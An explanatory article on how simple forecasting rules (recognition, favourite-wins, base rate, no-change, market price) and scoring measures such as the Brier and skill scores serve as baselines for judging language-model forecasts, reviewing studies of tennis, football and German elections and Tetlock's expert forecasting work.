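# Recognition and Simple Heuristics as a Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting Skill

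## What is a simple forecasting rule, and how is a forecast scored?

Researchers and tournament organisers use "forecasting" to mean putting a probability on an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts its rate in March. Weather services argued for much of the twentieth century about how to grade such forecasts, and much of the vocabulary still comes from them. In the last few years, researchers have asked large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, to make forecasts of the same kind. By 2026 some reported accuracy close to that of prediction markets, and people now often say that a chatbot forecasts about as well as a skilled person.

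Part of that accuracy may take little effort to achieve. Anyone can predict many future events correctly by following a rule that takes a few seconds to apply, such as predicting that the better-known player will win, that the bookmaker's favourite will win, or that today's prime minister will still be in office next month. Psychologists call such a rule a heuristic. It uses one or two pieces of information and ignores everything else. When researchers compare a more elaborate forecaster with such a rule, the rule becomes a baseline, a reference forecast that the forecaster has to beat before its score counts as skill.

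### Questions, resolutions and markets

A forecasting question is a statement about the future that will turn out true or false, together with a rule for deciding which. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give an example dated 1 July 2026 that asks whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The rule names the source that settles the question, an Office for National Statistics release on 13 August. Settling a question is called its resolution, and a question "resolves Yes" or "resolves No". The wording matters because the quarter was already over by 1 July, and the uncertainty was about a number that nobody had yet published.

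Forecasting questions come from two main sources, data series and forecasting platforms. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about unresolved events, and it separates dataset questions from market questions. A dataset question comes from a template and a data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date. A market question comes from a platform where people are already forecasting. One example in *ForecastBench* is whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035.

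Some of those platforms are prediction markets, such as Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract trades at 30 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is above 30% has a reason to buy and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, so the price works as the traders' joint estimate. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, collect probabilities from their users and publish an aggregate. Karger and colleagues classify both kinds of platform as "market". In their original design, until a market question resolved, they scored a forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, which matters for anyone who copies the crowd.

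### Asking a language model for a probability

A language model answers a forecasting question by generating text. A researcher puts the question into a prompt, and a small program extracts the number from the model's reply. In the simplest prompt that Karger and colleagues used, they give the model the question, some background and the rules for resolution. They tell it to act as an expert superforecaster (a person whom the firm Good Judgment has selected for a record of accurate forecasts) and to give a number between 0 and 1. If the model cannot answer, it is told to "pick the base rate", so the fallback is one of the simple rules. In a longer prompt, they ask the model to list reasons for No and reasons for Yes, write down a first probability, and consider whether it is too confident or not confident enough before giving a final one. This procedure does not guarantee that events a model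 puts at 70% will happen 70% of the time, so researchers have to check the forecasts against outcomes.

A forecast of a football match needs more than one probability because the match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the probabilities of these three results, after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The three probabilities have to sum to one, and a program rescaled them when a model's sum was slightly wrong. Half of the forecasts were closed-book, made from the model's training alone, and half were open-book, made with web search available. Schröder and colleagues observed no search in 15.5% of the open-book forecasts.

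They collected their forecasts before the matches. The alternative is a backtest, in which researchers pose questions that have already resolved and try to keep later information from the model. A backtest gives results at once, but that information can leak in through updated web pages or the model's training. In their backtest, Wang and colleagues had a separate model check web pages for anything published after the forecast date, and withheld any page that contained such material. They also blocked known prediction-market sites, because a model that finds the market price can simply repeat it.

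### Five rules, and the probability each one gives

Repeating the price is one of five rules that recur in research on this subject. The recognition and favourite-wins rules give a pick but no probability. To turn a pick into a probability, a forecaster looks up how often the rule was right in comparable past cases and uses that share.

The **recognition heuristic** applies when a person recognises one of two options and not the other, and it predicts that the recognised one ranks higher or wins. The rule comes from psychology, where Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), described it as arguably the most frugal of all heuristics, because it draws its inference from what a person does not know. In their version, no further information about the recognised option may reverse the choice. The rule's hit rate is called recognition validity. It equals C / (C +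 W), where C is the number of pairs in which the person recognised exactly one option and that option ranked higher or won, and W is the number in which it did not. With 65 correct pairs and 35 wrong ones, the recognition validity is 0.65 and the forecast for the recognised option is 65%.

Recognition validity depends on the subject as much as on the person. Recognising the name of a Swiss city is good evidence that the city is large, but almost no evidence of how far it is from the centre of Switzerland. Only data can show how high recognition validity is for matches and elections. The rule also gives no answer when a person recognises both names or neither, so a full set of forecasts needs a fallback for those pairs, most obviously 50%.

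The **favourite wins** rule predicts that the side with the higher ranking, or the shortest odds, will win. It needs a public ranking or a bookmaker, and it works even when the forecaster has heard of every side. The bookmaker's most likely outcome occurred in 68.3% of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). A probability forecast based on the rule might therefore give the favourite 68% and each of the other two outcomes 16% in every match. This loses a lot of information, because an overwhelming favourite and a marginal one get the same 68%. It also uses a little hindsight, because before the tournament a forecaster would have had to take the hit rate from earlier tournaments.

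The **base rate** rule forecasts the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. That share is already a probability, so the main task is choosing which cases count as similar. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), the base rate is the average rate of disruption in the training data, which was available before anyone made a forecast. Many other studies use the share of Yes outcomes among the questions they are scoring. This version is slightly unfair to the forecaster, who could not have known that share in advance, so it helps to check which version a study uses.

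The **no-change rule** is to predict that the present state of affairs will still hold when the question resolves. Meteorologists call this persistence, as in predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. For the question about protests in Niger, the rule gives No, because an unchanged count does not rise by 10%. The probability again comes from history. If the monthly count had risen by that much in 3 of the past 24 months, the forecast would be 12.5%. The rule needs some care with anything seasonal. One dataset question from Karger and colleagues asks whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on certain later dates than on a day in July. No is a very safe answer for a date in the following January, but that is because January is colder than July, not because of persistence.

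**Copy the market price.** This rule uses the probability that a market implies. On a prediction market, a contract at 30 cents implies 30%. Bookmakers' odds need adjusting because they include a margin. Suppose a home win pays 1.80 for every 1 staked, a draw 3.60 and an away win 4.80. Dividing 1 by each of these gives 55.6%, 27.8% and 20.8%, which sum to 104.2%. The surplus is the margin, or overround. Dividing each percentage by 1.042 gives 53.3%, 26.7% and 20.0%, which sum to 100%. Margins vary by type of bet and are large for exact scores. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026) puts the total for World Cup scorelines at 112%.

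Unlike the other four rules, the market price takes work to produce, even though it is trivial to follow. Traders may have used recognition, rankings, base rates and a great deal of private research to arrive at it, so beating it is a much harder test than beating a coin flip.

### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes/no question, the score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, and the worst possible score is 1.

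*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect the lowest, and best, average score when they state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

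A rule's pick needs to be converted to a probability before it is scored. Suppose a rule is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who follows it and claims certainty scores 0.30 on average, while one who makes the same picks but gives each a 70% probability gets a better score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Comparing a language model's probabilities with a rule's unconverted picks therefore gives the model an unfair advantage.

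For a football match, the score is the sum of the squared gaps for all three outcomes, and it can range from 0 to 2. With the probabilities from the odds above (53.3%, 26.7%, 20.0%) and a home win, the gaps are 0.467, 0.267 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 0.33. If the away side wins, the total is 1.00. A uniform forecast, which gives each outcome one third, always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. A uniform forecast over K outcomes scores 1 − 1/K (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026).

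The different versions of the Brier score can cause confusion. Brier himself summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his yes/no scores are exactly double the modern ones. In his example it rained on 3 days out of 10, and the best constant forecast, 30% every day, scored 0.42, which is 0.21 under today's convention. Scores for questions with different numbers of outcomes aren't directly comparable either. A three-outcome score of 0.50 for football is comfortably better than a uniform forecast would get, while a yes/no score of 0.25 for politics only matches a constant 50% forecast. Wang and colleagues use another form, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score). A constant 50% forecast scores 50 on it, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

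### Log score and calibration

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%. If the forecaster gave the outcome no chance, the penalty is infinite, whereas a Brier score is always finite. Researchers often set a floor on the probability to avoid this. *Forecast-Dojo* uses a floor of 0.001, which caps the penalty on any one question at about 6.9. The log score is also strictly proper, and it mostly ranks forecasters as the Brier score does, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, so that a 50% forecast scores exactly 1.

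Forecasts can also be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they put at 60% happen about 60% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by probability, often ten of equal width, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of events that occurred. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Brier published an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and he advised them to adjust their scale.

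A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. These forecasts lack resolution, which in statistics means the ability to separate occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not (a different sense from the resolution of a question). The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. For yes/no questions with base rate b, that last term is b(1 − b), which is also the score of the base-rate rule, which always forecasts b.

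### Skill, and a hundred questions

Weather forecasters learned long ago that an accurate forecast may show little skill. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists connected with the World Meteorological Organization, defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. The references it lists are random chance, persistence (the no-change rule) and climatology (the long-run average, or base rate).

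The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score, which is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number with no lower limit. The Joint Working Group cautions that skill scores are unstable on small samples, particularly when the event is rare.

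Suppose 10 of 100 questions resolve Yes, and a language model scores 0.08 on the set. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who always says 10% scores 0.81 on each of the 10 Yes questions and 0.01 on each of the 90 No questions, which averages to 0.09. One who always says 0% scores 0.10.

| Baseline: the same forecast on every question | Baseline's Brier score | Share of its error that a score of 0.08 removes |
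|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 68% |
| 0% (always No) | 0.10 | 20% |
| 10% (the base rate) | 0.09 | 11% |

The model's forecasts are the same in every row, yet it would be accurate to report that the model removed 68% of the error or only 11%, depending on the rule it is compared with. If a prediction market had covered the same 100 questions and its prices had scored 0.07, the model's skill against the copy-the-price rule would be −14%, and anyone who could look up the prices would have forecast better by copying them than by using the model.

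Actual studies show the same effect. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) reports a forecast of whether new words will turn up in a given community in a given year, with a Brier score of 0.067. The words turned up 90.2% of the time, so a constant forecast of 90.2% already scores 0.088. The reported forecast removes about a quarter of that error, which is respectable but less impressive than the score looks on its own. Language models can beat the base rate by even less. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models closed-book on questions from Polymarket. On those that resolved from mid-2025 on, four older Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That is 23% to 27% less error than a constant 50% forecast, but only 11% to 15% less than a forecast of the questions' base rate, which scored about 0.216.

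The same applies to football. The flat World Cup forecast above, 68% for the favourite and 16% for each alternative, would have scored about 0.48 over the tournament, against 0.67 for the uniform forecast. This rule takes seconds to apply and removes about 27% of the uniform forecast's error, so the same 27% reduction from a model would be evidence only that it can identify the favourite.

The fair baseline depends on the kind of question and on what the forecaster could have looked up. A score of 0.08, 0.19 or 0.50 means little until the reader knows what a trivial rule would have scored on the same questions. That is the figure to look for in most claims about how well language models forecast, and it is often missing.

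## How well does mere recognition predict matches and elections?

The recognition heuristic grew out of an experiment with an unexpected result. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, describes a quiz on city sizes in which he expected German participants to do better on pairs of German cities than on pairs of American ones. They did about equally well on both, although they had never heard of many of the American cities.

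Goldstein and Gigerenzer offered an explanation, first in a 1999 book chapter and then in their 2002 paper, which reuses some of the chapter's studies. People who have heard of only some cities can treat not recognizing a city as evidence about its size. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, around two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

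Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether people regularly choose this way by giving 22 University of Chicago students every possible pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities and asking which city in each pair was larger. They also asked the students which cities they had heard of. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they picked it 90% of the time on average. Another 21 students first learned that German cities with a team in the top football league tend to be larger, and that certain well-known cities have no such team. They then chose between one of those well-known cities and a city they had never heard of, which might have a team. The football information favoured the unknown city, yet the students chose the familiar one in 273 of 296 cases.

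### When fame follows the thing being predicted

Recognition helps only if people tend to hear more about the things that score high, which could happen through newspapers. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how many *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants between 1985 and 1997, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of those cities they had heard of. The number of articles correlated at 0.70 with the city's population and at 0.79 with the share of residents who recognised it, while recognition and population correlated at 0.60. For American cities and the German weekly *Die Zeit*, the corresponding figures were 0.72, 0.86 and 0.66.

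Recognition therefore follows news coverage more closely than it follows size. Essen and Dortmund are large cities, but they got little coverage in Chicago, and few people there had heard of them. The rule does no better than chance when coverage is unrelated to the quantity being predicted, and when coverage favours the low scorers, the unrecognised name is the better pick.

Recognition predicts city size unusually well. *The wisdom of ignorant crowds* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2011) lists recognition validities from earlier work by Hertwig and others: 83% for the population of American cities, 70% for the revenue of German companies, 69% for athletes' earnings, 67% for the wealth of billionaires and 61% for the record sales of musicians. *Forecasting from ignorance* (Pachur and Biele, 2007) reports that the ice hockey player whom people recognised had more career points in 81% to 94% of pairs.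 But career points, like fame, reflect past performance. A match next week depends on how good the players are now, and a player may be famous for winning five years ago.

### Why knowing less can score higher

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also worked out a formula for how well a person should do on a quiz of this kind, and it has an odd consequence. Take N objects, of which a person recognises n, and test the person on every possible pair. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, of three kinds:

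- In n(N − n) pairs the person recognises exactly one name, follows the recognition heuristic, and is right with probability α, the recognition validity.
- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs the person recognises both names and has to use whatever else he or she knows. The probability of being right is β, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the knowledge validity.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs the person recognises neither name and guesses, with probability ½.

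The expected share of correct answers is the number of pairs of each kind times the chance of getting that kind right, added up and divided by the total number of pairs:

f(n) = [ n(N − n)·α + ½n(n − 1)·β + ½(N − n)(N − n − 1)·½ ] ÷ [ ½N(N − 1) ]

Suppose there are 100 cities, α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Someone who recognises 50 of them can expect the following.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Chance of being right | Expected right answers |
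|---|---|---|---|
| One name recognised | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Both recognised | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| Neither recognised | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 |

With these values, someone who recognises 50 of the 100 cities gets 67.6% of pairs correct. Someone who recognises all 100 gets 60%, because both names in every pair are familiar, and someone who recognises none gets 50%. The best score, 68.1%, comes from recognising 60. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with a story about three sisters in Paris taking a test on German cities, in which the middle sister, who has heard of half of them, beats the eldest, who has studied them all.

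They call this a less-is-more effect. It appears whenever α is larger than β, provided both stay the same as the person learns more names. Learning a new name then has a drawback, because it turns some pairs the person would get right 80% of the time into pairs they get right 60% of the time.

In experiments with people, the effect has been small and hard to find. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the 22 largest cities in Germany and the 22 largest in the United States, and the students averaged 71.4% on the German cities and 71.1% on the American ones. The near tie is still surprising, since someone who knows only the five largest American cities in order and guesses the rest would get 71%. In another experiment, 16 Munich residents saw the names of American cities repeatedly over four weeks. Their accuracy on a repeated set of questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, apparently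 because names they had met only in the laboratory had begun to feel familiar.

### Two Wimbledons

Sports matches can be used to test the rule on events that have not happened yet. Serwe and Frings (2006), in *Who will win Wimbledon?*, chose sport because athletes' form rises and falls, whereas most earlier tests had used quantities that barely change, such as city populations. They asked 29 amateur tennis players and 96 university students about the 2003 Wimbledon men's singles. The students had typically heard of only about 5% of the competitors.

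When one of these people recognised only one of the two players in a match, the recognised player usually won. Herzog and Hertwig, who later reanalysed the data, put the median recognition validity, the share of such matches that the recognised player won, at 70% for the amateurs and 67% for the students. The participants picked the recognised player in more than 90% of these matches. But the typical student recognised exactly one player in only 13% of all matches and, guessing on the rest, got 52% right overall, barely better than chance. The typical amateur, who recognised exactly one player in 41% of matches, got 58% right.

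The collective version of the recognition heuristic reduces ties by pooling many people's answers. The forecaster asks a group which names they have heard of, ranks the competitors by the share of the group that recognised each one, and picks the higher-ranked competitor in every match. Because the ranking uses percentages rather than one person's yes or no, two competitors rarely tie. Pooling the students' answers gave a prediction for 94% of the 2003 matches and, with guesses on the ties, got 64% right. Pooling the amateurs' answers got 72% right, compared with 66% and 68% for the two official rankings of the men's tour and 79% for a bookmaker's odds.

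Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, repeated the exercise two years later with 79 amateurs and 105 laypeople. Recognition pooled over all participants picked the winner in 70% of the matches. They found this as accurate as or more accurate than predictions from the official rankings and from the seedings by Wimbledon's experts, though again less accurate than online betting odds. The advantage over the rankings is small. Herzog and Hertwig analyzed the two groups separately and got 68% for the amateurs and 67% for the laypeople, against 70% and 69% for the rankings and 79% for the odds.

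Herzog and Hertwig also converted the tennis rules into probabilities, so that the better-known player's predicted chance of winning rose with the gap in fame. They pooled the 223 matches of both tournaments, fitted their models on a random two thirds and scored them on the remaining third, and repeated this 100,000 times. The average Brier score was 0.211 for the recognition model, 0.212 for the model using official rankings, and 0.158 for the betting odds. Compared with a constant 50% forecast, the recognition model's score was 16% lower and that of the odds 37% lower.

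An even simpler forecast does nearly as well as the recognition model. If the better-known player wins 68% of the time, giving that player a 68% chance in every match scores 0.218. So most of the model's value came from knowing which player was more famous, and very little from knowing by how much.

Adding recognition to the rankings improved their score from 0.212 to 0.204, which suggests that recognition contains some information that the ranking formula misses. Adding it to the odds made their score slightly worse, at 0.161, presumably because bookmakers had already accounted for that information.

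### Football

Results for football are less consistent. Goldstein and Gigerenzer report an early study by Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal, who asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to forecast all 32 matches in the third round of the English FA Cup. The Turkish students, who knew very little about English football, got 63% right, while the British students got 66%. In 627 of the 662 cases where a Turkish student found one team wholly unfamiliar and the other at least somewhat familiar, the student chose the familiar team.

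In *Forecasting the fast and frugal way*, Andersson, Ekman and Edman (2003) asked about 250 people to predict the first round of the 2002 World Cup. Some were sports journalists, fans and coaches, and others knew very little about football. The experts were again no more accurate than the rest. They said they had relied on analysis and a lot of information, whereas the people with limited knowledge said they had gone by recognition and a few facts. A rule that followed the world rankings did better than most participants. As Pachur and Biele point out, the participants had to choose among several teams at once, which is not the task the heuristic describes, and Andersson and colleagues also defined recognition differently, so the study is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks.

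Pachur and Biele ran a stricter test before the 2004 European Championship. They asked 121 people in public places in Berlin which of the 16 national teams they had heard of and who would win each of the 24 first-round matches. They also asked 20 experts, recruited through the sports desks of newspapers and broadcasters. The average layperson had heard of 11 teams and could apply the rule to 9 matches, and 90% of the forecasts on those matches followed it. Among the matches that did not end in a draw, the recognised team won 71% of the time.

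More direct signs of strength predicted matches better than recognition did. In the matches where recognition could be used to pick a winner, Pachur and Biele found that the team ranked higher by FIFA won about 81% of the time and the team with the better qualifying record about 85%. The team that most of the experts preferred won 87% of the time, while recognition pooled across the laypeople was right 63% of the time. Over all the matches without a draw, individual experts were right 77% of the time and individual laypeople 65%.

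Pachur and Biele found no sign that knowing less was an advantage, and accuracy rose with the number of teams that people recognised. This was despite the laypeople meeting the condition for such an advantage, with an average recognition validity (α) of 0.71 and an average knowledge validity (β) of 0.60. If the matches had been random pairs, the formula would predict about 64% accuracy for a person who recognises 10 of the 16 teams and 60% for one who recognises them all. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that α and β were not constant, as both tended to be higher in people who recognised more teams. In any case, the predicted gap of four points is smaller than one match out of the 16 that Pachur and Biele could score.

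Herzog and Hertwig collected new data on two more tournaments and analyzed all five in the same way. For the 2006 World Cup, they asked people on the Basel university campus about the 23 players on each team, because people can more easily say whether they have heard of Ronaldinho than whether they have heard of the Bolivian national team. The table gives the share of winners that each rule picked, with answers pooled within each group.

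| Tournament | Whose recognition | Matches scored | Recognition | Official rankings | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon 2003 | 29 amateur players | 96 | 72% | 66–68% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2003 | 96 students | 96 | 64% | 66–68% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2005 | 79 amateur players | 127 | 68% | 69–70% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2005 | 105 laypeople | 127 | 67% | 69–70% | 79% |
| Euro 2004 | 121 people in Berlin | 16 | 66% | 75% | 75% |
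| World Cup 2006 | 113 people in Basel (player names) | 37 | 84% | 70% | 95% |
| Euro 2008 | 202 Swiss | 21 | 60% | 57% | 64% |
| Euro 2008 | 99 Germans | 21 | 60% | 57% | 64% |
| Euro 2008 | 216 people from other countries | 21 | 69% | 57% | 64% |

In these figures, recognition predicts about as well as the official rankings and nearly always worse than the odds. The one exception is the international group at Euro 2008, which beat the odds by a single match. To compare tournaments, Herzog and Hertwig divided each rule's margin over a coin flip by the odds' margin. The median ratio was 0.76 for recognition of individual players and 0.62 for the rankings, with wide, overlapping uncertainty. Herzog and Hertwig note that the odds have an advantage because bookmakers can adjust them until kick-off, while the recognition survey and the ranking date from before the tournament.

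These football hit rates overstate accuracy because they leave out draws, which neither recognition nor a ranking can predict. Eleven of the 48 group matches at the 2006 World Cup were drawn. Counting these as misses, recognition picked the right result in 31 of 48 matches (65%) and the odds in 35 (73%). The 65%, rather than the 84%, is comparable to hit rates that count draws, such as the 68.3% for the bookmaker's most likely outcome in 2026. The football samples are also so small that one match at Euro 2008 moved a hit rate by almost five points.

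Knowing too much can make the rule unusable. Of the 20 experts in Pachur and Biele's study, 18 had heard of every team and so could never apply it. At Euro 2008, the typical member of the public had also heard of every team, but not every player, and so could apply the rule only to player names. A language model that has read about every team in a tournament presumably cannot use the yes-or-no version and would need some graded measure of fame.

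### German elections

Gaissmaier and Marewski (2011), in *Forecasting elections with mere recognition from small, lousy samples*, tested the collective rule on four German elections. They surveyed 172 passers-by before the 2004 state election in Brandenburg, 59 Berlin students before the 2005 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia, and 66 and 34 people, mostly students, before the national elections of 2005 and 2009. Each person marked the party names they had heard of. Gaissmaier and Marewski ranked the parties by how many people recognised them, then counted how often the better-known party in each possible pair won more votes.

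Recognition ordered between 79% and 82% of pairs correctly. The comparison was with simulated opinion polls that drew random voters from the actual results. These are better than any real poll because no respondent lies or changes their mind. With 1,000 voters, the simulated polls ordered 94% of the pairs correctly in Brandenburg and 86% to 88% elsewhere. Smaller polls did worse. In North Rhine-Westphalia, recognition among the 59 students, who lived about 400 kilometres away, matched a simulated poll of about 400 voters.

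Recognition also predicts well when the sample is biased. In 2009, 44% of the people in the study intended to vote for the Greens, who got 10.7% of the national vote, so a forecast based on the sample's voting intentions was far off. But the people in the sample had heard of roughly the same parties as everyone else.

The figure of about 80% overstates how useful the rule is for predicting who will win an election, which is what most people want to know. The 2009 list had 27 parties, 21 of them too small to be in parliament. Of the 351 possible pairs, only 15 are between two of the six larger parties. Nearly all the participants had heard of all six, so recognition cannot separate them. The rule's success comes from the other 336 pairs, many of which match a party that everyone knows with one that hardly anyone does. The rule is almost no help in predicting a race between two well-known candidates.

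Ranking parties by recognition puts some small radical parties too high, because many Germans have heard of them but very few vote for them. Gaissmaier and Marewski found two simple remedies. The first was to ask people how they expected the parties to finish and average the answers, which beat recognition in almost every case. The second, used for the 2009 election, was to ask each person to guess how many people out of 100 would have heard of each party. This did about as well as averaging people's predictions, perhaps because what people knew about a party's size influenced their guesses about its fame.

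### Is it recognition, or something that goes with it?

Several psychologists doubt that people in these studies were using recognition alone. Someone who has heard of San Diego usually knows other things about it and may choose it because of them. Daniel Oppenheimer paired real, recognisable cities with invented ones, and his participants judged the invented cities to be larger. Ben Newell and Duane Fernandez concluded from two experiments that people combine recognition with other knowledge rather than relying on it alone. Benjamin Hilbig, Rüdiger Pohl and others objected to the usual measure, which is how often people's choices agree with the rule. A person who picks the recognised city in 90% of cases may not be following the rule, because someone who knew the right answers would often pick the same city.

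The heuristic's defenders have answered its critics in part. Pachur and Biele argue that studying forecasts avoids the problem of people already knowing the answer. They also compared the recognition heuristic with four other rules a layperson might use to choose a team: the richer country, the more populous country, the Western European country over the former Eastern Bloc one, and a simple count of all three. When a person had heard of only one team, recognition agreed with 91% of the laypeople's forecasts, compared with 75% to 85% for the other rules. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) reviewed ten years of research in *The recognition heuristic* and concluded that a substantial proportion of people follow the rule consistently, even when one or more other facts point the other way.

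This only partly answers the objection. Nobody knows next week's result, but a person who has heard of the French team probably also knows that it is good, and none of the four alternatives in Pachur and Biele's study includes that knowledge. Some people probably go by recognition alone, and others combine it with what else they know. The dispute matters a great deal for psychology but much less for using recognition as a baseline, because the recognition validities above come from comparing the names people recognized with the results. They would be the same however those people made their own picks.

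The more serious limit for a baseline is that well-known teams and players are not always strong. A team may be known for past wins, and Herzog and Hertwig mention players who are famous for a love affair or seem familiar only because their surname is common. Pooling helps when different people make different mistakes. On the Euro 2008 matches, the pooled recognition of players was more accurate than the individual recognition of 72% to 79% of the participants, even counting only the matches on which the individual had an answer. Pooling does not help when everyone has heard of the same name for a reason unrelated to how well it will do, as with the radical parties in Germany. Asking more people would then only make the wrong ranking more certain.

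## How far have experts and markets outrun simple rules?

Long before language models, researchers compared the forecasts of professional experts on politics and economics, and of betting markets, with rules that take seconds to apply. The experts and markets beat the rules by less than most people would guess.

### Tetlock's experts

The best-known measurement is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports on almost 20 years of predictions by 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give the total as 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give it as about 28,000. The two counts probably describe the same data, because each question had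 three possible answers, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert spread ten points across the three outcomes. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock compared these forecasts with several alternatives. One gave each outcome a 33% chance, which Tetlock likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another used simple algorithms that predicted more of the same, extending the no-change rule to trends. He also compared the experts with more elaborate statistical models and a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

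Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert did slightly better than the equal-odds forecast and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, while the statistical models beat everyone. The undergraduates did far worse than the experts, which popular accounts of the book usually leave out. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in one's own field made a difference, but style of thinking did. Experts who based everything on one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than equal odds. The foxes, who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, beat equal odds and sometimes extrapolation, though not by much.

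The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find dumb. Experts agree on the answers to many such questions and get them right, so leaving them out makes experts look worse. This is a good objection to the comparison with the chimpanzee, which gives every outcome equal odds, but a much weaker one to the comparison with extrapolation. An expert in the 1990s knew that war would not break out in Scandinavia, and the no-change rule gives the same answer. Adding a hundred questions like that would have widened the experts' lead over the chimpanzee and left their position against extrapolation about the same.

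Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated the results of his book, which found that experts had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The book did not show that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The base-rate finding matters more here, because anyone can extrapolate a base rate.

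The experts also had little reason to try hard. They were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads. Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so their forecasts couldn't publicly help or hurt their reputations (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The book measured how experts typically forecast, not how well people could forecast if they made an effort.

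### The Good Judgment tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a forecasting tournament to find out. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions over four years, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, which excluded those where "nothing will happen" is almost certainly right.

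Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA had set targets it considered ambitious: beating the plain average of the crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled that his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that the team's best method of combining forecasts beat the average of the control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

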